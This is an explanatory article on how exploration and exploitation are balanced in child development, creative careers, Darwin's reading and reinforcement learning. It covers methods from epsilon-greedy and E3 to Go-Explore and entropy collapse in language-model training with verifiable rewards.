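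The comparison could mean that children's choices become less random with age, or that their whole way of learning changes a lot at first and then less and less. Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, tested both ideas with 281 people aged 5 to 55. Participants made 25 choices on a grid of 64 tiles, each time opening a new tile or returning to one they had already opened. Neighbouring tiles gave similar rewards.

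Someone choosing at random would open about 21 different tiles in 25 choices. Five- and six-year-olds opened even more, so they weren't choosing at random. They preferred new tiles close to the last one and seldom returned to a tile with a high reward. Their average reward fell during each round, and their best tile was worse than the adults' best, so they explored too much for this task. Adults and children had the same number of choices, so having more years ahead gave children no reason to explore more here, unless they were following habits that help them elsewhere.

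Giron and colleagues described each person's choices with three numbers, which measured directed exploration, random exploration and generalisation. Generalisation is how far the person expects a tile's reward to carry over to its neighbours.

- Generalisation increased until about age 13.
- Directed exploration fell until about age 9.
- Random exploration fell until about age 8.

None of the three changed detectably after those ages in people up to 55. This looks more like a way of learning that develops in childhood and then stays the same than a response to having less and less time left, which should keep reducing exploration throughout adulthood.

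For the second idea, the researchers calculated the average reward for a million combinations of the three numbers. They then ran several algorithms that started from the values of the five- and six-year-olds and searched for better combinations. These algorithms were of two types, simulated annealing and stochastic hill climbing. Stochastic hill climbing picks new solutions at random but is more likely to pick better ones, and it becomes more selective as it cools.

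The best-performing algorithm, a version of hill climbing that cooled quickly, also most resembled human development. In both, the three numbers changed in the same directions, quickly at first and then very little. People also became more like one another with age, as expected if they are approaching similar solutions.

People's path diverged from the algorithm's at around ages 14 to 17. Adults generalised less and explored uncertain tiles less than the algorithm did, yet earned about as much, so quite different settings can work similarly well in this task. Giron and colleagues didn't measure mental effort, but they suggest that adults settle for less demanding settings because generalising widely and tracking uncertainty take effort.

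The resemblance is weaker evidence than it may seem. An algorithm's steps don't correspond to a set number of years, so the match is mainly in the direction and shape of the change, and many kinds of learning are fast at first and slow later. The model also predicted young children's choices less well, so some of what it counts as randomness may be strategies it doesn't include. Like the gannet researchers, Giron and colleagues compared different individuals of different ages. Testing the same children every few years would have its own problem, because they would get better at the game through practice.

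### Hot streaks

Career records can cover decades of one person's work. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied hot streaks among 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. A hot streak is a period of unusually successful work, measured by auction prices for artists, IMDb ratings for directors and citations within ten years for scientists.

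The researchers sorted each person's works by style or topic and measured how varied they were:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n,

where pᵢ is the share of works in style i and n is the number of works. H is 0 if all the works share a style and 1 if every work has a different one. Six paintings, four in one style and two in another, give 0.36. For Jackson Pollock, H was 0.59 before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he made his famous drip paintings. The chemist John Fenn went from 0.55 to 0.25 when he concentrated on the method that later won him a Nobel Prize.

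Liu and colleagues tested whether this was more than chance by comparing the real careers with copies in which the hot streak began at a random time. Work was more varied than expected before a real hot streak and less varied during it. A shift from varied to focused work coincided with the start of a hot streak more often than in this random baseline, by 20.5% for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. These are relative increases, so if the baseline chance were 10%, a rise of 20% would make it 12%, and most such shifts could still occur without a hot streak beginning. A hot streak was less likely than the baseline to begin when people explored without focusing afterwards or focused without exploring first.

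The order of events fits the idea that people explore until they find something good and then exploit it. But success can also cause focus. A painter whose drip paintings sell well has a reason to make more of them, and a scientist with a widely cited paper can get money to continue. Sometimes focus and success come from a single decision. Peter Jackson's hot streak includes the three *Lord of the Rings* films, which share a story, a cast and many of the same fans, so they count as both focused work and repeated success. Liu and colleagues controlled for career stage and for differences between individuals, but those controls can't show whether focus led to success, success led to focus, or one decision produced both.

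### Darwin's reading

Charles Darwin's reading moved in the opposite direction. Darwin kept lists of the books he read from 1837 to 1860, and Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2015), in *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks*, found the full text of nearly all the English non-fiction. A computer model described each book as a mixture of 80 topics. They then measured how surprising each new book was, given what Darwin had read before:

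D = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where qᵢ is the share of topic i in the new book and pᵢ is its share in the earlier reading. If Darwin's reading had been 90% geology and 10% travel, another book with the same mixture would score 0 bits, and a book with the proportions reversed would score 2.5.

The researchers compared each book Darwin read with the one before it and with everything he had read so far. The figures below show how the results for his actual reading order differ from those for the same books in shuffled order, with no book placed before its publication date. Negative numbers mean that Darwin stayed closer to familiar topics than he would have in the shuffled order.

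| Period | Compared with the last book | Compared with all earlier books |
|---|---|---|
| 1837–1846, writing up the *Beagle* voyage | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| 1846–1854, studying barnacles | −0.96 | −0.06 |
| 1854–1860, working on *On the Origin of Species* | +0.32 | +0.26 |

Darwin read most narrowly from one book to the next while studying barnacles, and most widely while preparing the *Origin*. A statistical model given no information about his life placed one change in September 1854, within a week of the day he began sorting his notes on species. However, this date may reflect overfitting. Murdock (2019), in *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers*, reports that a standard test for overfitting supports dividing Darwin's reading into periods when each book is compared with all earlier books, but not when it is compared only with the previous one, and the 1854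 date came from the second comparison.

Murdock and colleagues suggest that Darwin may have done his early exploring before his reading lists begin. He had already spent almost five years on the *Beagle*, which had a library of at least 180 titles. Or he may have needed to master some subjects before he could usefully explore others, as the adult gulls perhaps did.

Liu and colleagues also measured the work people produced, whereas Murdock and colleagues measured what Darwin read. After 1854 Darwin was concentrating on a single book and read widely in order to write it, so those years could count as a period of focus by the measure Liu and colleagues used for Pollock and Fenn.

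None of these records can show that exploring first causes later success, because people choose when to broaden or narrow their work. A scientist who senses that an idea is promising may drop everything else for it, and the idea would have done well even without the earlier exploration. To separate the effect of exploring first from the promise of the idea, someone other than the scientist would have to decide the order, for example by randomly assigning grants for two years of work on unfamiliar topics.

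## How reinforcement learning schedules exploration

Developers decide how much a reinforcement learning agent explores at each stage of training. They can compare several schedules on the same task, whereas nobody can rerun a scientist's career with the exploration moved to another decade.

Exploring is harder in a game or maze than in a bandit problem because the agent may need many correct actions in a row within one episode (a single run through the task) to reach a new state. A state is the agent's current situation, such as its position and the keys it carries.

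Langford, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with a chain of states that works like a combination lock. In each state, one action moves the agent to the next state and the other sends it back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. If the chain has n links, an agent that acts at random needs n correct choices in a row, and on average this takes

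2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2

steps. A systematic agent remembers which action worked in each state, walks to the first state where it doesn't yet know, and tries an action there. Even if it always tries the wrong action first, it needs only n(n + 3)/2 steps.

| Links in the chain | Random actions, average steps | Systematic search, most steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 20 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 65 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 230 |
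| 50 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1,325 |

Epsilon-greedy can do worse than acting at random. In *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent given 5,000 episodes solved a chain of length 11 by acting at random, but only one of length 8 with epsilon-greedy. If an agent prefers the wrong one of two actions in every state and epsilon is 10%, it takes the right action only 5% of the time. Its chance of taking ten right actions in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion, compared with 1 in 1,024 for random choices.

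*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses the term "deep exploration" for methods that account for what an action lets the agent learn later. The first correct action on the chain earns no reward and teaches the agent little, but it leads towards states where the agent can learn more.

One such method extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward from each action. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) trains several estimates on different samples of the agent's experience. The agent picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it for the whole episode, much like Thompson sampling with one draw per episode. This method performed well on long chains, but a version with the same kind of network that drew a new estimate at every step did not. The agent therefore has to follow one estimate long enough to reach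 something new.

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) uses a similar test, called DeepSea, in which an agent must take 20 correct actions in a row. An agent that acts randomly needs about a million episodes, while a bootstrapped DQN with 20 estimates needs about 5,200. The DQN's estimates also include fixed random components, which make some of them higher for places the agent has never visited. Without these components, the estimates would probably differ little, because every early episode earns zero.

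### Epsilon, entropy and novelty

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the original DQN agent for Atari video games, lowered epsilon linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, then kept it at 0.1 for the other nine million. About 14.5% of the agent's choices were therefore random, most of them after epsilon had stopped falling.

Under this schedule, long runs of random actions become rare much faster than single random actions do. At the start, any ten consecutive actions are certain to be random. The chance that all ten are random falls to about 1 in 400 halfway through the decline and 1 in 10 billion by the end. After that, the agent mostly tries small variations on what it already does.

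An entropy bonus is another way to keep an agent's choices varied. If the agent takes action a with probability pₐ, its policy entropy is

H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ,

which is zero if it always takes the same action and highest if it takes all of them equally often. During training, the agent maximises its expected reward plus β × H. For a single choice, the best policy is then the softmax rule with a temperature of β, so lowering β during training gradually reduces exploration.

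*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists this method among the more advanced alternatives to epsilon-greedy. The method keeps the agent from settling on one action too early, but it does not account for how familiar each state is. On the chain, the bonus keeps both actions equally likely until the agent finds the reward, which still takes about two million steps with 20 links.

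Novelty bonuses do depend on familiarity. A common form adds

c / √n(s, a)

to the reward for taking action a in state s, where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has done so before and c is a constant. After 100 visits, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after the first, and after 10,000 it is a hundredth. Exploration thus fades separately in each part of the environment, whereas epsilon falls everywhere at once. The agent also learns to value a familiar corridor if it leads to an unfamiliar room, so novelty bonuses can produce deep exploration.

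An agent that plays a video game from screen images may never see exactly the same image twice, so counting visits doesn't work. Developers instead use approximate counts, or measure how badly the agent predicts something about what it sees. In random network distillation, one network learns to predict the output of another network whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error serves as the exploration bonus, which is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks with repetition.

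A fading bonus can also lead an agent to abandon a promising area. Suppose it explores half of the left corridor in a maze, then happens to turn right and stays until it has exhausted the right corridor. By then, the bonus near the left entrance is also gone, and the network may have lost what it learned about reaching the unexplored half. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. The best novelty-seeking agents averaged about 11,500 points on it by 2019, according to *Go-Explore* (2019).

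### Known and unknown states

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), Kearns and Singh proved that an agent can avoid exponential search. Their algorithm, E³ (for "explicit explore or exploit"), treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to predict the results accurately. It works as follows:

1. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there.
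2. In a known state, it plans T steps ahead with a model of the known states, in which a single extra state stands for everything unknown.
3. If some plan that stays within the known states earns nearly the most that any plan could, the agent follows it.
4. Otherwise, it follows the plan that is most likely to reach an unknown state.

At least one of these two kinds of plan must be available. Suppose no run of T steps can earn more than 100 points, and every plan that stays in known states falls at least 5 points short of the best possible average. The best plan must then earn at least 5 points on average from runs that enter unknown states. Each of those runs earns at most 100 points, so they must make up at least 5% of all runs, and the agent can find a plan that enters unknown states at least that often.

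Exploration has to end because the number of states is finite and each becomes known after a limited number of visits. In the proof, this limit grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies it by 16. Kearns and Singh acknowledge that their bounds are far too large to show that the algorithm is practical.

The third step requires the agent to know how much reward the best plan could collect. If it doesn't know this, it can explore every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it starts exploiting. Kearns and Singh also suggest a more gradual schedule, in which the agent explores with probability 1/t after t actions. Decreasing epsilon-greedy lowers the probability of exploring in a similar way, but each decision to explore produces one random action, whereas in E³ it produces a whole plan for reaching an unknown state. On the chain,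 that plan could mean 15 correct steps followed by something new.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) removed the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting. Its agent assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward from then on, and follows the best plan under that assumption. The agent then either earns nearly as much as possible or learns that the assumption was too optimistic.

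Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.6 per step where it is, and an unfamiliar room is ten unrewarded steps away. The agent assumes the room gives the highest possible reward, 1 per step. If it plans 20 steps ahead, it expects a total reward of 12 from staying and 10 from going, so it stays. If it plans 40 steps ahead, it expects 24 from staying and 30 from going, so it goes.

Brafman and Tennenholtz designed *R-max* to work against opponents too. An opponent may be able to keep the agent away from unknown states, so an agent that has decided to explore could fail to learn anything or collect any reward. With *R-max*, the agent doesn't need to know in advance whether it will learn or collect reward.

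According to Langford, in a task with S states and A actions, epsilon-greedy needs about Aˢ exploratory steps in the worst case, while E³ needs about S²A. A later algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, needs about SA, and no algorithm can do better. With 20 states and two actions, that is about a million steps for epsilon-greedy, 800 for E³ and 40 for Delayed Q-learning, ignoring constants and the required accuracy. But the number of steps Delayed Q-learning needs grows faster than E³'s as the required accuracy increases or the task gets longer, so it doesn't replace E³ in every case.

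These guarantees haven't always led to good performance. Rao and Whiteson point out that *R-max* does poorly in practice because the agent explores randomly in each state until it has enough data. The theory also assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. If one wrong action permanently traps the agent in a poor part of the environment, an agent without prior knowledge can learn to avoid that action only by taking it.

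E³ and *R-max* also need a list of states to count, and making one is impossible for most video games. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) replaces the counts with a set of models that all fit the agent's experience so far. In the exploration phase, the agent goes where the models' predictions differ most, and what it observes there rules out some of the models. It then uses the remaining models to seek reward.

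### Exploring before there is a reward

Developers often change a reward several times before an agent behaves as they want, and may have to collect new experience after each change. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked how much an agent must explore, without seeing any reward, to be ready for any reward a developer might choose later. This is sampling before choice, because the agent's actions during exploration don't count towards its score.

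Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state and each point in the episode, the agent pretends that the only reward is for being in that state at that time, and learns policies that get it there.
2. It picks from all these policies at random, follows them for many episodes and records what happens.
3. From the records, it estimates where each action leads.
4. When someone supplies a reward, it plans with these estimates and collects no more data.

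Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't learn much about them, but it can safely ignore them. Suppose there are 100 states, an episode lasts 10 steps, each step earns at most 1, and the final policy may fall 0.1 short of the best. The agent can ignore any state that it has less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of reaching at a given step, whatever it does. Even if this applied to every state at every step, and each visit were worth the full 10 points, the loss would be at most

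100 × 10 × 10 / 200,000 = 0.05.

With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a permitted shortfall of ε, the number of exploratory episodes is of order

H⁵S²A / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less when ε is small. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can need fewer than about H²S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case. For one reward known in advance, about H²SA/ε² are enough, so preparing for every reward takes about S times as many. With 100 states, reward-free exploration therefore saves data only if the developer will try roughly a hundred rewards or more, and the extra factors of H in the upper bound could raise that number.

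Later algorithms explore more efficiently. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) directly reduces the uncertainty about every policy under every reward, instead of learning to reach one state at a time. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm that is more efficient by a further factor of H. It uses a novelty bonus of 1/n instead of 1/√n. After 100 visits, that bonus is a hundredth of its first value rather than a tenth, so the agent moves on from familiar states sooner.

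In large environments, the agent has to generalise from the states it has seen, and whether it can do this efficiently depends on what it may assume. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) cites a proof that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the episode length H if the agent may assume only that the best policy's values follow a linear formula. If the way actions change the state follows a linear formula, the number grows only as a power of H.

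### Returning before exploring

An agent that acts randomly with probability epsilon at every step may fail to get back to the interesting places it has found. If epsilon is 10%, the chance of taking 100 steps without a random action is about 1 in 38,000. Lowering epsilon to 1% raises that chance to 37%, but the agent then hardly explores once it gets there.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, call this problem derailment, and use the term detachment for losing track of promising areas, as in the example with two corridors. Their Go-Explore algorithms deal with both by keeping an archive of the places the agent has reached. In the main version for Atari games, the agent repeats these steps:

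1. It picks a saved place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. It returns there by restoring the saved state of the game, without playing through it again.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction.
4. It adds any new places to the archive, and replaces the saved route to a familiar place if it has found a better one.

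The algorithm keeps the archive small by shrinking each screen to a coarse grey image and treating screens with the same image as one place, or "cell".

On the chain, an agent that always restores the furthest state it has reached needs two tries per link on average, or 40 tries for 20 links. Being able to restore a state makes the problem much easier, as Kearns and Singh had already noted about earlier work that gave the agent a "reset" button.

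The routes in the archive are fixed lists of actions, so a small disturbance can make them fail. In a second phase, the algorithm trains a network to reproduce the best routes in a version of the game with random disturbances. Training starts the agent near the end of a route and moves the starting point backwards as the agent succeeds.

| Game | Best earlier algorithm | Average human | Go-Explore, exploration phase | Go-Explore, trained policy |
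|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,463 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 69,571 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,351 | 13,385 | 7,588 |

The trained policies beat the average human in all eleven games that Ecoffet and colleagues chose for being especially hard. The policies often scored higher than the exploration phase, partly because the second phase could combine routes from ten separate runs. The disturbances may explain why the score fell in Gravitar.

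Defining each "place", or cell, by the room, the player's position, the level and the keys greatly raised the average score on Montezuma's Revenge, to about 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. The algorithm still explored by random actions, but its cells now separated screens by the differences that mattered in the game.

Another version can't restore saved states and has to learn to travel back to them. With the same information about rooms and keys, it averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge, far less than the version that restores states but far more than earlier algorithms. Its scores were still rising when training stopped. After returning to a state, it explored partly by taking random actions and partly by setting itself new goals. The goals led to over four times as many new cells as the random actions.

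In a simulated robotics task, an arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with no reward until it succeeded. A standard algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based novelty bonus also found none, although it used the same definition of a place as Go-Explore and had 50 times as much experience. It got bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which is consistent with derailment. Go-Explore found ways to reach every shelf, and the trained policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

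### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

Go-Explore searches one game thoroughly. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related environments so that it can adapt to a new one within a few episodes, using its memory of earlier episodes. For example, it might have ten episodes in an unfamiliar maze and have to maximize its total reward across them.

Norman and Clune (2023) found in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that a single policy trained for that total can learn never to explore. In one of their tasks, an agent moves around a dark room where each hidden location gives a reward between −4 and 2. The agent loses 1 point on average when it visits a new location. But a third of the locations are good and worth 1 point on average, so an agent that reliably returns to good ones gains an average of 1/3 of a point per later episode for each location it has tried. With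 nine episodes left, it gains 3 points for the 1 it lost.

At the start of training, however, the agent doesn't reliably return to good locations it has found. If it returns to one with probability q in each later episode, it gains only 3q points on average, so exploring loses points overall unless q is above 1/3. While q is below 1/3, training discourages exploration, and without exploring, the agent never finds good locations to practise returning to.

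First-Explore trains two policies. The exploit policy learns to maximize reward in one episode, using what the agent saw while exploring. The explore policy gets credit when the next exploit episode does better than all previous ones, regardless of the reward earned while exploring. After training, the researchers test how many episodes the agent should explore before switching permanently to exploiting. This is an explore-then-commit rule in which the agent has learned both how to explore and how to use what it finds.

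| Method | Bandit, 100 choices | Dark rooms, 10 episodes | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² (one policy) | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD (one policy) | not included | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX (one policy, fading novelty bonus) | not included | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In the bandit task, one arm always gave a reward of 0.5, and the others averaged 0 but could be much better. Four of five RL² agents learned to take the safe arm every time and scored exactly 50 points. When the researchers lowered the safe arm's reward to 0, RL² explored and did well, although the task now offered less reward. In the maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot, so they avoided all the traps but collected no treasure.

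First-Explore also beat two standard bandit algorithms, upper confidence bound (116.8) and Thompson sampling (123.3), by switching sharply from exploring to exploiting after about ten choices. This is consistent with the long-run penalty for committing, because 100 choices is a short horizon and First-Explore had been trained on many bandits of the same kind.

The explore policy has two weaknesses. It is trained only to improve the next exploit episode, so it may miss exploration that would make later exploration more effective. It also ignores negative rewards, and Norman and Clune warn that a cooking robot trained this way might try things that injure people or damage the kitchen. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore policy's training.

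### When to explore within an episode

First-Explore explores or exploits for a whole episode at a time, while epsilon-greedy chooses between the two at every step. In *When should agents explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) compared these timescales with periods of exploration within an episode, which researchers had seldom studied. They trained agents on seven Atari games, running each method three times per game. In explore mode, an agent either acted at random or pursued novelty through random network distillation. In exploit mode, it took the action with the highest estimated value.

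The agents that had exploration periods within an episode did better overall than those that could switch between exploring and exploiting at every step or only between episodes. Timing matters because the same amount of exploration can take an agent to very different places. An agent that explores for 10% of a 1,000-step episode might take 100 separate random actions or explore for ten periods of ten steps. The ten-step periods can take it much further from its usual path.

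Some agents switched after a set number of steps or with a fixed probability. Others switched when their predictions went wrong, which the researchers measured, leaving out discounting, as

|reward expected earlier − reward received since − reward expected now|.

If an agent expected 50 points, has since received 10 and now expects another 15, the discrepancy is 25. A large discrepancy suggests that the agent doesn't understand its current situation well. The threshold for switching adjusted automatically during training, because scores differ greatly between games and predictions improve over time.

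The best arrangement varied from game to game:

- In Frostbite, switching on wrong predictions clearly beat the equivalent method that ignored them. It was the only game with such a clear difference.
- In Phoenix, among the agents that explored at random, only one escaped from a mediocre strategy. It ignored its predictions, but bandit algorithms adjusted how long it spent in each mode, and its pattern of exploration changed radically during training.
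- In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent spent a large share of its time exploring throughout training.
- Starting each episode in explore mode reliably helped in some games and reliably hurt in others.

The total share of exploration didn't predict an agent's score, so a schedule that sets only this share, as a declining epsilon does, leaves out much of what affects the score. A decline could still help, because in many games agents scored well only once exploration had fallen far below half of all steps. With so many methods and only three runs of each, some methods may have scored highest in individual games by luck.

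An agent often knows the beginning of a game well, so exploring there may waste time and keep it from reaching less familiar parts. In a strategy game such as StarCraft, however, the first few decisions determine what the player can do later, so exploring early in each game may be better. A schedule that depends only on the stage of training can't distinguish these cases.

### Adaptive switching in 2025 and 2026

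Recent agents decide when to switch from exploring to exploiting in several ways. In *Learning When to Switch* (2025), for example, an agent in a maze learns during the episode how much progress to make before it stops exploring. It starts without a map or any information about the maze's complexity. Performance improved by 23% in small mazes and 55% in medium-sized ones, which suggests that timing matters more when there is more to explore, at least up to that size.

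*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins each episode by sending the agent to the edge of what it has explored, and the agent then heads for the main goal from there. Each phase has a maximum number of steps, so a failed attempt to reach the edge can't use up the whole episode. As in Go-Explore, the agent returns before it tries something new, but it uses a learned policy to get there and has a goal for the second phase.

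*Learning Actionable Information Landscapes for Multimodal Active Sensing in Hawkmoths* (2026) takes its switching rule from the movements of hawkmoths searching a flower for nectar. The simulated moth smooths its uncertainty over time:

smoothed uncertainty = (1 − λ) × current uncertainty + λ × previous smoothed value.

The moth explores until its smoothed uncertainty falls below a lower threshold, and starts exploring again only if it rises above a higher one. Suppose λ is 0.9, the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.5, and the moth is exploiting with a smoothed uncertainty of 0.2. If its uncertainty jumps to 1 for a single step, the smoothed value rises only to 0.28 and the moth keeps exploiting. If the uncertainty stays at 1, the moth starts exploring on the fifth step. The gap between the thresholds keeps the moth from switching back and forth when small changes in uncertainty would repeatedly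 cross a single threshold.

Other researchers build exploration into the agent's estimates, so it needs no separate modes for exploring and exploiting. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* aims to get deep exploration from one network instead of the 20 or more in a bootstrapped DQN. *EUBRL* (2025) directs the agent towards whatever it is uncertain about. It includes a test called Lazy Chain, in which the agent loses a point for every move but can also do nothing. An agent that gives too much weight to the immediate penalty may never leave the middle of the chain, much like the agents that learned to spin in the maze.

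These studies use different tasks, mostly mazes, chains and simulated searches, so their results can't show which way of switching is best. A fair comparison would give all the methods the same learning algorithm and the same amount of experience, as Pîslar and colleagues did for their own variants. It would also need to include tasks where mistakes do serious harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the examples of a drone that can't crash thousands of times and a medical system that can't test dangerous treatments at random. In such tasks, the method that finds the reward soonest may still be unusable.

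## How language models explore, in training and in use

Unlike an Atari agent that begins by pressing buttons at random, a language model starts reinforcement learning with strong tendencies from its earlier training. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it learned from a vast amount of text. It may therefore solve a maths problem on one attempt in five before receiving any reward, whereas an agent choosing tokens at random would almost never write a correct solution. But the learned probabilities also determine which solutions the model tries.

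### Training on problems with checkable answers

Developers often train models on maths and programming problems because a computer can check the answers. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
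3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in the other answers less likely.

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. For a problem that the model solves on 1% of attempts, all eight answers are wrong 92% of the time. As in the chain of states described earlier, the agent has to find a reward by chance before it can learn from it.

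This is close to sampling before choice, as is the training of a game-playing agent. However, GRPO is designed only to raise the reward of each attempt, and gives no credit for the information an attempt might provide.

### Why entropy falls early

Researchers usually average policy entropy over all the tokens a model writes. If H is the entropy, exp(H) is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, which is a drop from about 1.21 choices per token to 1.07. Both numbers are small because grammar or arithmetic almost determines most tokens. The model has a real choice at only a few tokens, and *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however".

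Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how early in training entropy falls. In runs of 2,400 steps with 11 models, the first 200 steps accounted on average for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. The last two thirds of training added very little.

They also derived what drives the fall. For one standard way of updating a policy, the change in entropy at each step is approximately

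−η × Cov(log p, A),

where η is the learning rate, p is the probability of an action, A is its advantage, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likely actions tend to have high advantages. Suppose a model starts a certain kind of problem with an equation 90% of the time and with a diagram 10% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If equations work better and training raises their share to 95%, entropy falls to 0.20. If diagrams work better and their share rises to 20%, entropy rises to 0.50.

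Entropy therefore falls when training mostly rewards what the model was already likely to do. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on problems the model found easier. A few tokens had a much larger effect than the rest. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

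Some of the lost entropy is harmless, because a model that has learned the right answer should be more certain of it. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found that tokens in failed answers have higher entropy than tokens in successful ones. Average entropy therefore falls when a model makes fewer confused attempts. It also falls when a model forgets all but one of its solution methods, and the model might need the ones it lost. A model can also become more certain than its accuracy justifies. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models whose entropy collapses further are also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

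### A ceiling on gains

Cui and colleagues found that a simple equation fits the relation between accuracy on test problems, R, and entropy, H:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. As entropy approaches zero, exp(H) approaches 1, so accuracy can't rise above b − a. With invented values of 0.25 for a and 0.65 for b, accuracy is 19% at an entropy of 0.6, 34% at 0.2, and only 40% at zero.

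The researchers fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in programming. Accuracy followed the same curve under three training algorithms, which suggests that switching to another algorithm of this kind won't raise the ceiling.

However, the equation describes runs in which nobody controlled entropy, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other models and kinds of training data have given different patterns. Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives at two model sizes and found that how entropy changed during training did not reliably indicate which objective gave the most accurate model. A developer can use the equation to predict where an unmodified run will level off, but it doesn't set a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

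### New solutions or familiar ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training finds new solutions or only makes the model produce familiar ones more often. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

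1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose that before training, a model solves half of the problems 60% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 31%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%, because even at 2% per attempt, it nearly always succeeds at least once in 256. If training raises the 60% to 90% and lowers the 2% to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 drops to 50%.

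Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with few attempts, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva benchmark than its trained version.

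A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a maths problem may reach the right answer by guessing. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest questions it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one solution was valid. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

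Lower entropy explained only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Adding randomness after training spreads probability over many tokens, most of them useless, and doesn't bring back a particular method that training has made unlikely. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts.

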